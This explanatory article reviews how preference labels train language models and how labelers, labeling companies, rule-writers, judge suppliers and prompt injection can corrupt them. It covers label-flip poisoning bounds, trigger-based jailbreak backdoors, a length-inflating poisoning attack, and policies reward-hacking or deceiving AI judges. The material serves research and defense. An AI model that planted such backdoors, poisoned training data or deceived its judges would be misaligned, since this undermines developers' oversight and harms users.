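# Human Labelers and AI Judges as Targets of Manipulation in Preference Training

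## How preference labels train a model, and where AI judges replace people

In preference training, a developer adjusts a language model using judgments about which of two answers is better. A preference label records one such judgment, for example that answer A to a prompt was better than answer B. Preference training comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and it accounts for much of the difference between a program that continues a document and an assistant that answers a question.

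Until about 2022, these labels came almost entirely from labelers, people whom a developer pays, usually through another company, to compare answers. Developers now also use AI judges, language models that compare answers in a labeler's place. Both are worth manipulating because changing the labels changes the model trained on them. A labeler can take a bribe, work under somebody else's name, or click through a task without reading it. An AI judge processes text that outsiders may have written, applies rules that someone can edit, and can make the same mistakes as the other models its developer would use to check it.

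### From one label to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it when it does well. Traditionally, the environment supplies the reward, such as the score in a video game. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced that reward with a person's judgments. The person compared two short clips of the program's behavior and picked the better one. The aim was to train the program to behave as the person preferred, using as few comparisons as possible.

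Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to produce InstructGPT. Its procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is still a good example for following a label from beginning to end.

Labelers first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. A separate network, the reward model, was trained on these comparisons to estimate, as a single number, how much the labelers would like a given answer to a prompt. In the final step, reinforcement learning, GPT-3 (now called the "policy", the field's term for whatever chooses the actions) wrote answers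 to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Labelers influenced this step only through the reward model, which scored each answer so that an algorithm called proximal policy optimization could make high-scoring answers more likely.

The labelers were about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. OpenAI found them through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. If they split the work evenly, each would provide 2.5 percent of the labels, or at least roughly 5,000 comparisons. They agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. That is about as high as agreement gets in such work; researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. But it also means that two honest labelers chose differently on more than a quarter of the comparisons, so a single dishonest label looks like an ordinary disagreement.

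The conversion of choices into numbers rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule that also serves to rank players or teams from the results of their matches. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form, in which *r* is the reward of an answer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The exponentials of these scores are 4.48 and 1.65, so the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 4.48 divided by 6.13, or 73 percent. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of each choice's predicted probability. In this example, that loss is 0.31 for a label favoring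 A and 1.31 for a label favoring B. With a one-point gap, the unexpected label also has about 2.7 times as strong an effect on the scores, and a false label will often be an unexpected one.

Suppose ten labelers compare the same two answers and seven choose A. The reward gap that best fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or 0.85. If one of the seven switches to B, the best-fitting gap falls by about half, to the logarithm of 6/4, or 0.41.

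The reinforcement learning step can then magnify the change. It maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty limits this movement because the reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble the ones it trained on. The ideal policy under this penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At a β of 0.1, the seven-to-three labels would raise the odds of A over B by a factor of about 4,800 relative to the starting model, and the six-to-four labels by a factor of about 58. These numbers are only an illustration, since real training stops well short of this ideal and a real reward model fits many thousands of pairs at once.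 They do show why a small β, which allows larger changes in pursuit of reward, also leaves the policy more exposed to errors in the labels.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model by inverting that last formula. The reward of an answer becomes β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, the extra term cancels, so the labels can train the policy directly, as in an ordinary classification task. DPO uses the same labels as training with a reward model, so a false label affects the policy under either method.

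Preference training fits a model to the judgments of particular people working under particular instructions. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and they do not claim that it follows human values in general. The labelers were fairly interchangeable. Reward models trained on four fifths of them predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6 percent accuracy, against 72.4 percent for the people they had trained on. Whoever writes the instructions decides many labels at once. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training labels, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

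### Putting a model in the labeler's place

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic kept nearly all of this process but changed the source of some of the labels. They did this partly to make the goals of training easier to understand. An outsider can learn little about those goals from tens of thousands of human labels, but can read and debate a short list of written principles, which the researchers called a constitution. They also conceded that the method further automates decisions and may well obscure them.

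The researchers started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would answer a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the rest. After each answer, they used two fixed instructions to have the model criticize what it had written and then rewrite it in light of the criticism. They drew the pair of instructions at random from a set of 16 principles they had written, and ran the cycle four times per prompt. They then trained a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

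In the next stage, an AI judge supplies the labels. The revised model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The judge, which Bai and colleagues call the feedback model, then received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles for comparing them. The label was the probability that the judge assigned to each option. If it assigned 70 percent to answer A, the reward model was trained on that figure, which worked much better than rounding it to a simple choice of A. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, none of them labeled by a human. The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF, and this variant is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

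The same reward model also trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, about 43 percent of the total. Human labels had also shaped the helpful model that wrote the critiques. In one version of the experiment, that model was also the judge, and it reasoned in writing before choosing. Someone who corrupted the human helpfulness labels could therefore also have influenced the AI-generated data.

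Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and the models almost never gave the canned refusals that Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave. The comparison is somewhat biased against the human labels, though, because Bai and colleagues told these raters to prefer answers that explained their objections over evasive ones. The crowdworkers who produced the older training labels had simply picked the more harmless answer, which probably favored evasion. Some of the apparent advantage of AI labels may therefore come from better instructions.

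Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing human-labeled answer pairs for three tasks (summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue) and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They then trained one reward model and policy on the human labels and another of each on the AI labels, all starting from the smallest PaLM 2 model. The AI judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the results because they had found that a model's choice can depend on which answer comes first.

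Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with AI labels to a baseline without preference training 71 percent of the time on summaries and 63 percent on helpful dialogue. They preferred the policy trained with human labels to the same baseline 73 and 64 percent of the time. The two policies tied in direct comparison, with the AI-label policy winning 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88 percent of the AI-label policy's answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-label policy and 64 percent for the baseline. Combining AI and human labels brought no gain over human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labeling costs less than a tenth as much as human labeling.

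The judge matched the human choice on 78 percent of summary pairs, compared with the 73 to 77 percent at which people agree with one another on that collection. The comparison probably favors the judge, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human labeler had been highly confident. Agreement also depended heavily on the judge's size. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched people on 62.7 percent of the pairs, where random guessing would match about 50 percent.

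These 2023 results come from models that are now long out of date, so they are mostly of historical interest. They explain why developers moved toward AI judges, which gave equal quality at a tenth of the cost. The experiment did not test manipulation, since nobody was trying to influence either the people or the judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, treats the substitution as a single change of symbol, in which the probability that an AI prefers an answer replaces the probability that a person does. The outcome then depends on how closely the first probability tracks the second and how the remaining bias affects the trained model. When someone manipulates the judge, they choose the direction of that bias.

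### Comparing pairs and scoring single answers

A judge can give its verdict in several forms, and the form affects what an attacker has to achieve. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, defines a judge as a function of the model's weights, the samples it evaluates, and a context that holds the instructions, criteria and any worked examples. Pointwise judging gives one sample an absolute score, pairwise judging gives a preference between two, and listwise judging ranks more than two. Human labelers do all of these as well. For example, OpenAI's contractors ranked answers and also rated their quality from 1 to 7.

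Lee and colleagues tried pointwise judging alongside their main experiment. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 while the policy was training, without a separate reward model. The researchers averaged all the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge assigns 20 percent to a rating of 6, 50 percent to 7 and 30 percent to 8, the score is 7.1. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60 percent of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small judge's pairwise labels.

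Pointwise judging also takes much less compute than pairwise judging during training. In a common type of reinforcement learning, the policy generates several answers to each prompt and the algorithm rewards those that beat the group's average. For eight answers, a pointwise judge makes eight judgments, while a pairwise judge that compares every pair makes 28, or 56 if it judges each pair in both orders. For this reason, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, relied mainly on pointwise scores from 0 to 9. Even so, judges that reasoned at length before scoring used as many machines as the policy did.

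A pairwise judge compares two answers, which should make an absurdly inflated verdict harder to obtain, but the order of the answers can affect its choice. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so it avoids the order effect but has no second answer for comparison. The timing of the judge's work probably matters more than either difference. In the original form of RLAIF, the judge finishes before reinforcement learning begins, and only the reward model scores the policy's new answers. A judge that scores directly receives every answer the policy writes during training, and each one is a chance for the policy to stumble on text that scores well for bad reasons. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, some policies did learn to deceive their judges in this way.

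### What developers disclose

Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can use the check as the reward. For everything else, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, describe RLHF and RLAIF as still the predominant training methods. AI judges also now do more than produce preference labels. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI used classifiers based on GPT-4 to test whether GPT-4's answers broke a set of human-written rules. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers first used AI judges to produce cheap preference labels, then to evaluate finished models, and more recently to give rewards according to a rubric, a written list of criteria for a particular task.

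It is harder to learn how much a given commercial model relies on labels from people and how much on labels from AI judges. Anthropic is a useful case because it introduced the constitutional method and publishes documents about each model. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." So people still make preference labels for a recent model, or at least for the line of models it belongs to. According to the card, the stages after pretraining aim to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution.

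Unlike the 16 short principles of 2022, that constitution explains the developer's intentions and the reasons behind them in detail. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the document, calls it a crucial part of the training process. In *Claude's Constitution* itself, Anthropic gives the document final authority over the company's vision for the model and aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. An edit to the constitution would matter more than an edit to any one rubric, but it would also be public.

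Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form that covers Claude Opus 5 for the European market, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. It also lists private data sets from outside parties, synthetic data, some of it from Anthropic models that are not on sale, and chats from users who pressed a feedback button or otherwise agreed to the use of their data. Through these chats, members of the public can supply something close to a preference label without going through a labeling company.

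Neither the summary nor the system card's account of the training process gives the number of preference labels, the share made by AI judges, the models that served as judges, the rubrics, or the names of the labeling platforms. An outsider can read the top-level rules and tell that both people and models contribute, but cannot work out how much damage one corrupt labeler or one compromised judge could do. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists training data and methods as undisclosed for two other Anthropic models of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Other developers may well use a different mix of human and AI labels, and disclose more or less about it.

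### Where manipulation can enter

Three terms for attacks on this process overlap in everyday use. Poisoning means putting false examples or labels into training data to change the model trained on them. A labeler bribed to mark down every answer that criticizes a certain company is poisoning the data. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a secret trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the prompt, so the model passes ordinary tests. Poisoning can create a backdoor, and so can tampering with a model's weights. Prompt injection is text that a model should only evaluate but obeys as an instruction. It can work on an AI judge because the judge receives its rules and the answer it is evaluating as a single stream of text. Human labelers may believe a confident falsehood, but they are unlikely to mistake a command inside an answer for an order from their employer.

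What an attacker can do depends mostly on their role in the labeling process. A labeler controls their own choices. The labeling company controls much more, because it picks the workers, passes on the instructions and delivers the finished file. It could also alter honest workers' labels without their knowledge. When an AI judge produces the labels, labelers and labeling companies can influence training only indirectly, through human labels that were used to train the judge or that the developer mixes with the judge's labels.

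Outsiders write some of the text that labelers and AI judges have to consider. OpenAI took most of the prompts for InstructGPT from its customers. Ouyang and colleagues capped the number at 200 per user account, which also limits how much any one customer can put in front of the labelers. The posts in Lee and colleagues' summarization task came from Reddit users.

Whoever writes the rules for an AI judge can affect many labels by editing one sentence. Each harmlessness label in Bai and colleagues' experiment depended on one of 16 principles, chosen at random, so changing a single principle would have affected about 11,400 of the 182,831 labels, or 6 percent. An average InstructGPT contractor would have made 2.5 percent of the labels. Bai and colleagues also noticed that using many principles produced a more robust reward model than using only one, which suggests a partial defense. Human labelers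 follow written rules too, and the old instructions seem to have rewarded evasive answers, but a person who receives a strange new instruction can at least ask about it.

The supplier of the judge model controls its weights, and through them the labels on every task the judge performs. Human labeling has no exact counterpart to this supplier, although the reward model in RLHF also starts from pretrained weights, which OpenAI supplied itself for InstructGPT.

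The policy also belongs on the list, even without an attacker. Training moves it toward whatever scores well, and reward hacking occurs when it scores well without serving the scorer's purpose. Bai and colleagues saw a mild case when they trained for too long and the model began adding stock reassurances to its answers to most harmful prompts. The penalty for straying from the starting model, which Ouyang and colleagues used with purely human labels, is meant to limit the same problem.

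| Position | What it can change | Exists with |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | Individual choices, by false or careless labeling | Human labels; with AI labels only through human data behind the judge or mixed with its output |
| Labeling company | Choice of workers, instructions as passed on, the delivered file of labels | Human labels; with AI labels only where it supplies data to train or check the judge |
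| Author of the judged text | The prompt or the answers under comparison | Both; prompt injection applies to AI judges |
| Writer of the rules | Labeling instructions for people; rubric or constitution for a judge | Both |
| Supplier of the judge model | The judge's weights, including any backdoor in them | AI labels |
| The policy itself (no attacker needed) | Its own answers, which training pushes toward high scores | Both |

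## What theory says about dishonest labelers and altered labels

An average InstructGPT contractor supplied about 2.5 percent of the labels, but even a labeler with a small share can have a large influence on the model, depending on how the developer combines the labels. Economists have long studied the same problem in elections and auctions, and researchers have recently applied their methods to preference training. Other researchers have calculated how many labels an attacker would have to change to steer a model toward a chosen target. These results all assume simplified models of training, so they are more useful for identifying weak points than for predicting what would happen at a particular company.

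### Whether lying pays

A way of combining preferences is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misreporting what they want. Majority voting between two candidates is strategyproof, since voting against your favorite can never help them win. With three candidates it usually isn't, because supporters of a candidate with no chance can do better by voting for whichever of the two front-runners they prefer.

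Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this definition to labelers. Each labeler has their own reward function and cares about how the trained policy will behave. Let *J*ᵢ(π) be the average reward that labeler *i* would give to the answers of policy π. Training is strategyproof if, for every labeler *i* and whatever labels the others submit,

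$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\pi_{\text{honest}})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\pi_{\text{dishonest}})\right]$$

where the two policies are those that result when labeler *i* labels honestly and when they label in any other way.

One of their proofs contains a small example in which a labeler gains by lying. It has two labelers and two features, which could be detail and warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both. Answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. One labeler values only detail and the other only warmth, so A is worth 1 to them in total and B 3/4. A method that maximizes the total picks A. But if the labeler who values detail also pretends to dislike warmth, A's reported total falls to 1/2 and B wins. The liar gains 1/4 and the other labeler loses 1/2.

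Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Their proof concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each labeler's rewards separately and maximizes the sum. Suppose ten labelers care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about British spelling, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.9999 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Answer B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on British spelling and 0.99995 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. With honest labels, A beats B by 9.999 to 0.01 in total reward.

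Now suppose the method allows weights of up to 10, and the eleventh labeler falsely reports a weight of 10 on bullet points. B's reported total rises to 9.9995, just above A's 9.9990, so the policy learns to give B. The liar gains 0.01, while the others lose nearly everything. The lie works because the honest labelers use only a tenth of the weight the method allows and have no reason to oppose bullet points.

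In practice, labelers don't enter a weight. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a stronger preference means more consistent choices. Someone with a mild preference picks the answer they prefer somewhat more than half the time, and someone with a strong preference picks it almost always. A labeler can therefore exaggerate a preference for bullet points by always choosing the answer with more of them. The example is still extreme, built to make the loss as large as possible, and the proof gives no reason to think that real pairs of answers often look like this.

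Making training fully strategyproof can greatly reduce how well the result serves labelers overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit to labelers in the worst case, however much data it has. For 40 labelers, that is 2.5 percent. The proof treats preference training as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must always follow the same voter, whose favorite may suit nobody else.

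Their partial remedy, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), replaces the sum with a median. It estimates each labeler's weights with a margin of error, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable medians within those margins. In the example above, the reported weights on bullet points are ten zeros and one 10. Their average is 0.91, but their median is 0 and would still be 0 if the liar had reported a million.

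The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates leave some room for lying. The most that a labeler can gain shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of labels per person, so four times as many labels halve it. The policy also falls short of the best one by an amount that is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

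if we leave out logarithms and a factor for how well the data covers the relevant answers. The left-hand term comes from the difference between a median and an average, and only hiring more labelers reduces it. The other term is *k* times larger than it would be with a single labeler, even if all the labelers want the same thing. For 40 labelers with 5,000 comparisons each and 4,096 features, a typical number for a small language model, the terms come to about 10 and 36. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that is no guarantee at all.

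The guarantee also requires that the developer can raise or lower each feature of the answers independently, which seems unrealistic when, for example, longer answers tend to be more detailed. The developer must also know which person gave each label, because somebody who works under several names gets several votes in the median.

Another approach is to pay for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to draw out honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check them against. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. A payment large enough to keep a labeler with mild opinions about the model honest could also be much smaller than a bribe.

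### When a label gives only a direction

A result from August 2026 seems to point the other way. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study ordinary RLHF, which pools labels without regard to who gave them. They prove that the trained model benefits or harms each person exactly as much, on average, as a lottery that draws a labeler at random for each question and follows that person's choice. If labelers always choose the answer they value more, however slight the difference, this lottery is strategyproof, because a labeler who prefers A but votes for B only makes A less likely.

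The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what a dishonest labeler can misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues let labelers misreport how strongly they feel, while Wojtowicz and colleagues let them misreport only which answer they prefer, so someone who always picks their favorite can't exaggerate any further. In the example with eleven labelers, ten would vote for A and one for B, so the model would choose A ten times out of eleven, and the eleventh labeler couldn't raise B's share above 1/11 by lying.

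The drawback is that strong preferences count for no more than weak ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of lottery can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a few people care a great deal and a large majority leans slightly the other way, so strategyproofness can bring a large loss in their theory too. The loss was limited on four sets of real human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, because this pattern did not occur in them.

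Real labelers are noisier than the result requires, which restores some room for exaggeration. The theory also assumes that people's values are linear in a fixed set of features and that the model will face the same questions as the labelers did. Perhaps more importantly, it describes a model that picks between two answers in proportion to the votes, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward the highest-scoring of very many answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) compares preference training to a Borda count, an election in which candidates earn points for each rival they beat, and notes that labelers can gain by misreporting their preferences in such a system. A labeler who wants A to win can mark down its main competitor against every other answer, including worse ones.

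In all of these arguments, labelers have a true preference to report or hide. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labelers often have no such preference and make up an opinion on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent labelers from existing data, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer who decides whose labels to keep can therefore change many results without anybody lying.

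### Counting the flips

Strategyproofness offers little protection against bribery, because a bribed labeler wants the money and may not care how the model behaves. The number of labels an attacker has to flip, called the attacker's budget, is a more useful measure both for bribery and for intruders who edit a finished file of labels.

Suppose that 60 of 100 labels favor answer A over answer B. Flipping 11 of those 60 reverses the majority, leaving 49 for A and 51 for B. The best-fitting reward gap moves from 0.41 in favor of A to 0.04 in favor of B. If the labels came from an AI judge, a single altered rule could change all 100.

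Real training fits many thousands of comparisons together, so an attacker can need to change fewer labels than counting majorities would suggest. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider an attacker who can change labels but not the prompts or answers. In their theory, a reward model represents each answer by a fixed set of features and learns one weight per feature. If there are 160,000 comparisons but only 4,000 weights, many different sets of labels produce the same weights, and the attacker can pick the set that requires the fewest changes. They prove lower and upper bounds on the number of label changes needed to reach a given target, and that adding features to the reward model never reduces that number.

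They tested this on an existing attack that makes a model's answers longer by flipping 5 percent of the labels, about as many as two average InstructGPT contractors would have supplied. Their method cut the number of flips by 20 to 30 percent on a collection of 160,800 comparisons, depending on the model, and by 8 to 13 percent on a collection of 73,907. It made no difference on a collection of 3,820, as the theory predicts for so little data. The reduction on the largest collection is partly due to a weaker attack. With the smallest model, their version made answers 27 percent longer, compared with 55 percent for the original attack.

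The bounds assume that the attacker knows the reward model's features and can adjust each label's probability continuously, and that training leaves the features fixed. Training usually changes the features, and the guaranteed minimum can then be much lower, although Kusaka and colleagues think this worst case is probably too pessimistic.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) proves similar limits for DPO, which needs no reward model. The proof assumes a log-linear policy, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Flipping a label then changes the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each update to the weights, by a vector that stays the same throughout training. The length of this vector is at most 2β, where β is DPO's penalty constant.

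To make training settle on a target policy, the flipped labels must cancel the push that the clean labels would exert at that policy. If this push has length *g*, the attacker needs at least *g*/(2β) flips. For example, a push of 100 with a β of 0.1 requires at least 500 flips. The formula gives a minimum for any attack, whereas experiments on real models have found poisoning rates that are sufficient.

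Yang and colleagues also derive certificates, conditions under which no attack with *K* flips can succeed. One of them is

$$(g - \varepsilon)^2 > B^2\left(K + \mu K(K-1)\right)$$

where ε is the error that the attacker will tolerate, *B* is the largest effect of any single flip, and μ measures how closely the effects of any two flips can line up, from 0 to 1. Suppose that *B* is 0.2 and the attacker can flip 100 labels. If all the flips push in the same direction, they can add up to 20. If no two of them line up at all, they can reach only 2, and at a μ of 0.1 they can reach at most 6.6. A varied set of comparisons is therefore harder to attack.

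If a certificate's condition holds, no attack can reach the target, but if it fails, an attack may or may not exist. Each certificate covers a single target policy, and the calculation starts from clean labels, which a developer who suspects tampering may not have. Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This offers little protection because approximate methods can do well. In a small test with 50 real comparisons and a known successful attack of seven flips, both methods tested found all seven in under a second.

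### Training that tolerates false labels

The size of a flip's effect depends on the two answers, not on which one won, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases a defense on this. Its Trim-K method ranks the comparisons by how much damage a flip could do, discards the top *K*, and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps the top *K* but gives them less weight.

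For a log-linear policy whose weights stay within a bounded region during training, there is a proven limit on how far any attack that flips at most *K* labels can move the result from that of ordinary DPO on clean data. The limit combines the error from discarding honest labels with the effect of any flipped labels that remain. The developer must choose *K* in advance. The guarantee fails if *K* is lower than the true number of flips, while a *K* that is too high discards more good data than necessary.

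The researchers tested the method on 160,000 comparisons with 30 percent of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. The defense is best suited to an attack that flips the labels with the largest effects. Against that attack, trimming reduced the distance to the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. When the flips were chosen to reach a particular target, trimming combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. An attacker who chooses flips for their direction as well as their size can evidently avoid most of the protection.

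When the attacker had a smaller budget, the defense sometimes moved the policy further than the attack did. A developer who expects one or two corrupt labelers among 40 might therefore be better off without the defense. The main experiments used a simple policy built on 384 fixed features, so they provide little evidence about training a full language model.

Any defense based on a flip budget works poorly against an altered rule for an AI judge. If the rule affects every label, *K* is the size of the whole dataset and trimming leaves nothing to train on. If the altered rule is one of 16 principles, as it would have been in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, trimming would discard about 6 percent of the data, mostly data the rule didn't affect. A developer who records which principle produced each label could remove the affected labels after discovering the change.

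### From labels to people

An attacker who relies on bribes has to recruit people, and each of them might talk. Suppose, as another illustration, that an attacker bribes 20 labelers and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the plot. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance of exposure is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

At the same rate, one insider who alters a judge's rule would have a 5 percent chance of being exposed, and might affect far more labels.

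The 64 percent figure depends heavily on the labelers acting independently. If 20 colleagues work for the same manager and would either all talk or all stay silent, the chance of exposure falls back to 5 percent. Real groups are probably somewhere in between. Similarly, a panel of AI judges that make the same mistakes provides fewer independent opinions than it has members. A labeling company can also avoid having to bribe any workers by changing the file after they have finished.

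## Experiments that plant false human preferences

Most experiments on false preference labels imitate what a dishonest labeling company could do. Researchers take a finished set of honest labels, change some of them, train a model on the result and measure how it behaves. These experiments measure fairly precisely how much damage a given share of false labels can do, but they show little about how hard it would be to get those labels past a real developer.

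### A simulated malicious labeler

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a labeler who wants a way around a model's safety training. The labeler writes harmful prompts, as the job requires, but adds a secret trigger to each one, then marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as better. If the attack works, the trained model behaves safely in normal use but complies with harmful requests on any topic when the trigger is present.

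Rando and Tramèr could not afford to hire a labeling workforce, so they used a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons in which people had judged answers for harmlessness. They picked some at random, added the trigger to the prompts and swapped the labels. They then put two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, through supervised fine-tuning (imitating the preferred answers), reward model training and proximal policy optimization (PPO).

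Without poisoning, the reward models scored the harmless answer higher about 75 percent of the time, whether or not the trigger was present. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut that figure to 44 percent on prompts with the trigger. Poisoning 5 percent cut it to about 28 percent, nearly reversing the models' original preference. Poisoning 10 percent hardly lowered it further.

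On prompts without the trigger, the smaller reward model's accuracy was between 74 and 75 percent at every level of poisoning, slightly above the unpoisoned version's 73 percent. A reward model can fit both the false and the honest labels because the trigger distinguishes them. Without a trigger, false labels would conflict with honest labels on similar prompts and eventually lower the accuracy. An accuracy test would have to include the trigger to reveal the backdoor, and only the attacker knows the trigger. Searching the data for harmful prompts doesn't help either, because safety data is supposed to contain them.

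The backdoor was much harder to get into the finished model. Rando and Tramèr gave each policy 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score the answers. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned at least 5 percent of the data, or about 2,100 comparisons. They thought poisoning this much might be impractical for a real attacker.

### Why reinforcement learning weakened the backdoor

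During reinforcement learning, the developer reuses the attacker's prompts, but the reward model scores the policy's own answers, so it can reward a harmful answer only if the policy generates one. A larger share of poisoned data helps the attacker because it strengthens the reward model's reversed preferences and trains the policy on more prompts that contain the trigger.

At 44 percent accuracy on triggered prompts, the reward model is close to chance. Harmful answers would therefore receive only slightly more reward than harmless ones on average, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model probably outweighs the difference. At 28 percent, the reward model scores harmful answers higher much more consistently. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some false labels because it already has to handle disagreement among honest labelers.

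Poisoning 3 percent of the data was enough to create a backdoor in two variations of the experiment. One ran reinforcement learning over the prompts twice, but its backdoor was weaker than the one from 5 percent poisoning. The other poisoned only conversations about murder, and its backdoor worked well on murder but not on most other harmful topics.

### Splitting the labeler's job

In the Anthropic data, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. Rando and Tramèr note in a footnote that these tasks could be split between two people, and that Anthropic had not explored this because it got good results with one person per prompt. They didn't test the split, but a rough calculation suggests that it would work well against their attack.

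Suppose that 5 percent of the labelers are corrupt and the developer randomly assigns who ranks the answers to each prompt. Then 5 percent of the prompts contain the trigger, but honest people rank the answers to 95 percent of those. The trigger appears with an honest label 19 times as often as with a false one, and only 0.25 percent of all comparisons are poisoned as the attacker intended. Corrupt labelers would have to make up about half of the pool before the labels on prompts with the trigger began to favor harmful answers.

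This protection depends on random assignment, which the labeling company often controls. It also does nothing against an attacker who doesn't need special prompts.

### Longer answers and planted names

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether flipping preference labels could make a model give longer answers without making it noticeably less safe. Longer answers cost customers more because many services charge by length. The researchers flipped 5 percent of the harmlessness labels in a public collection of about 330,000 comparisons and used the altered data to train a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters.

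The poisoned model's answers were longer than a clean model's on 73 percent of prompts, and their average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments). This required choosing carefully which labels to flip. When Wang and colleagues flipped labels at random among those that favored a shorter answer, the model's answers were longer on only 57 percent of prompts, and 13.7 percent of them were harmful. Careful selection was more effective than random flipping and harder to notice, because only 9.9 percent of the answers were harmful, compared with 7.4 percent for the clean model.

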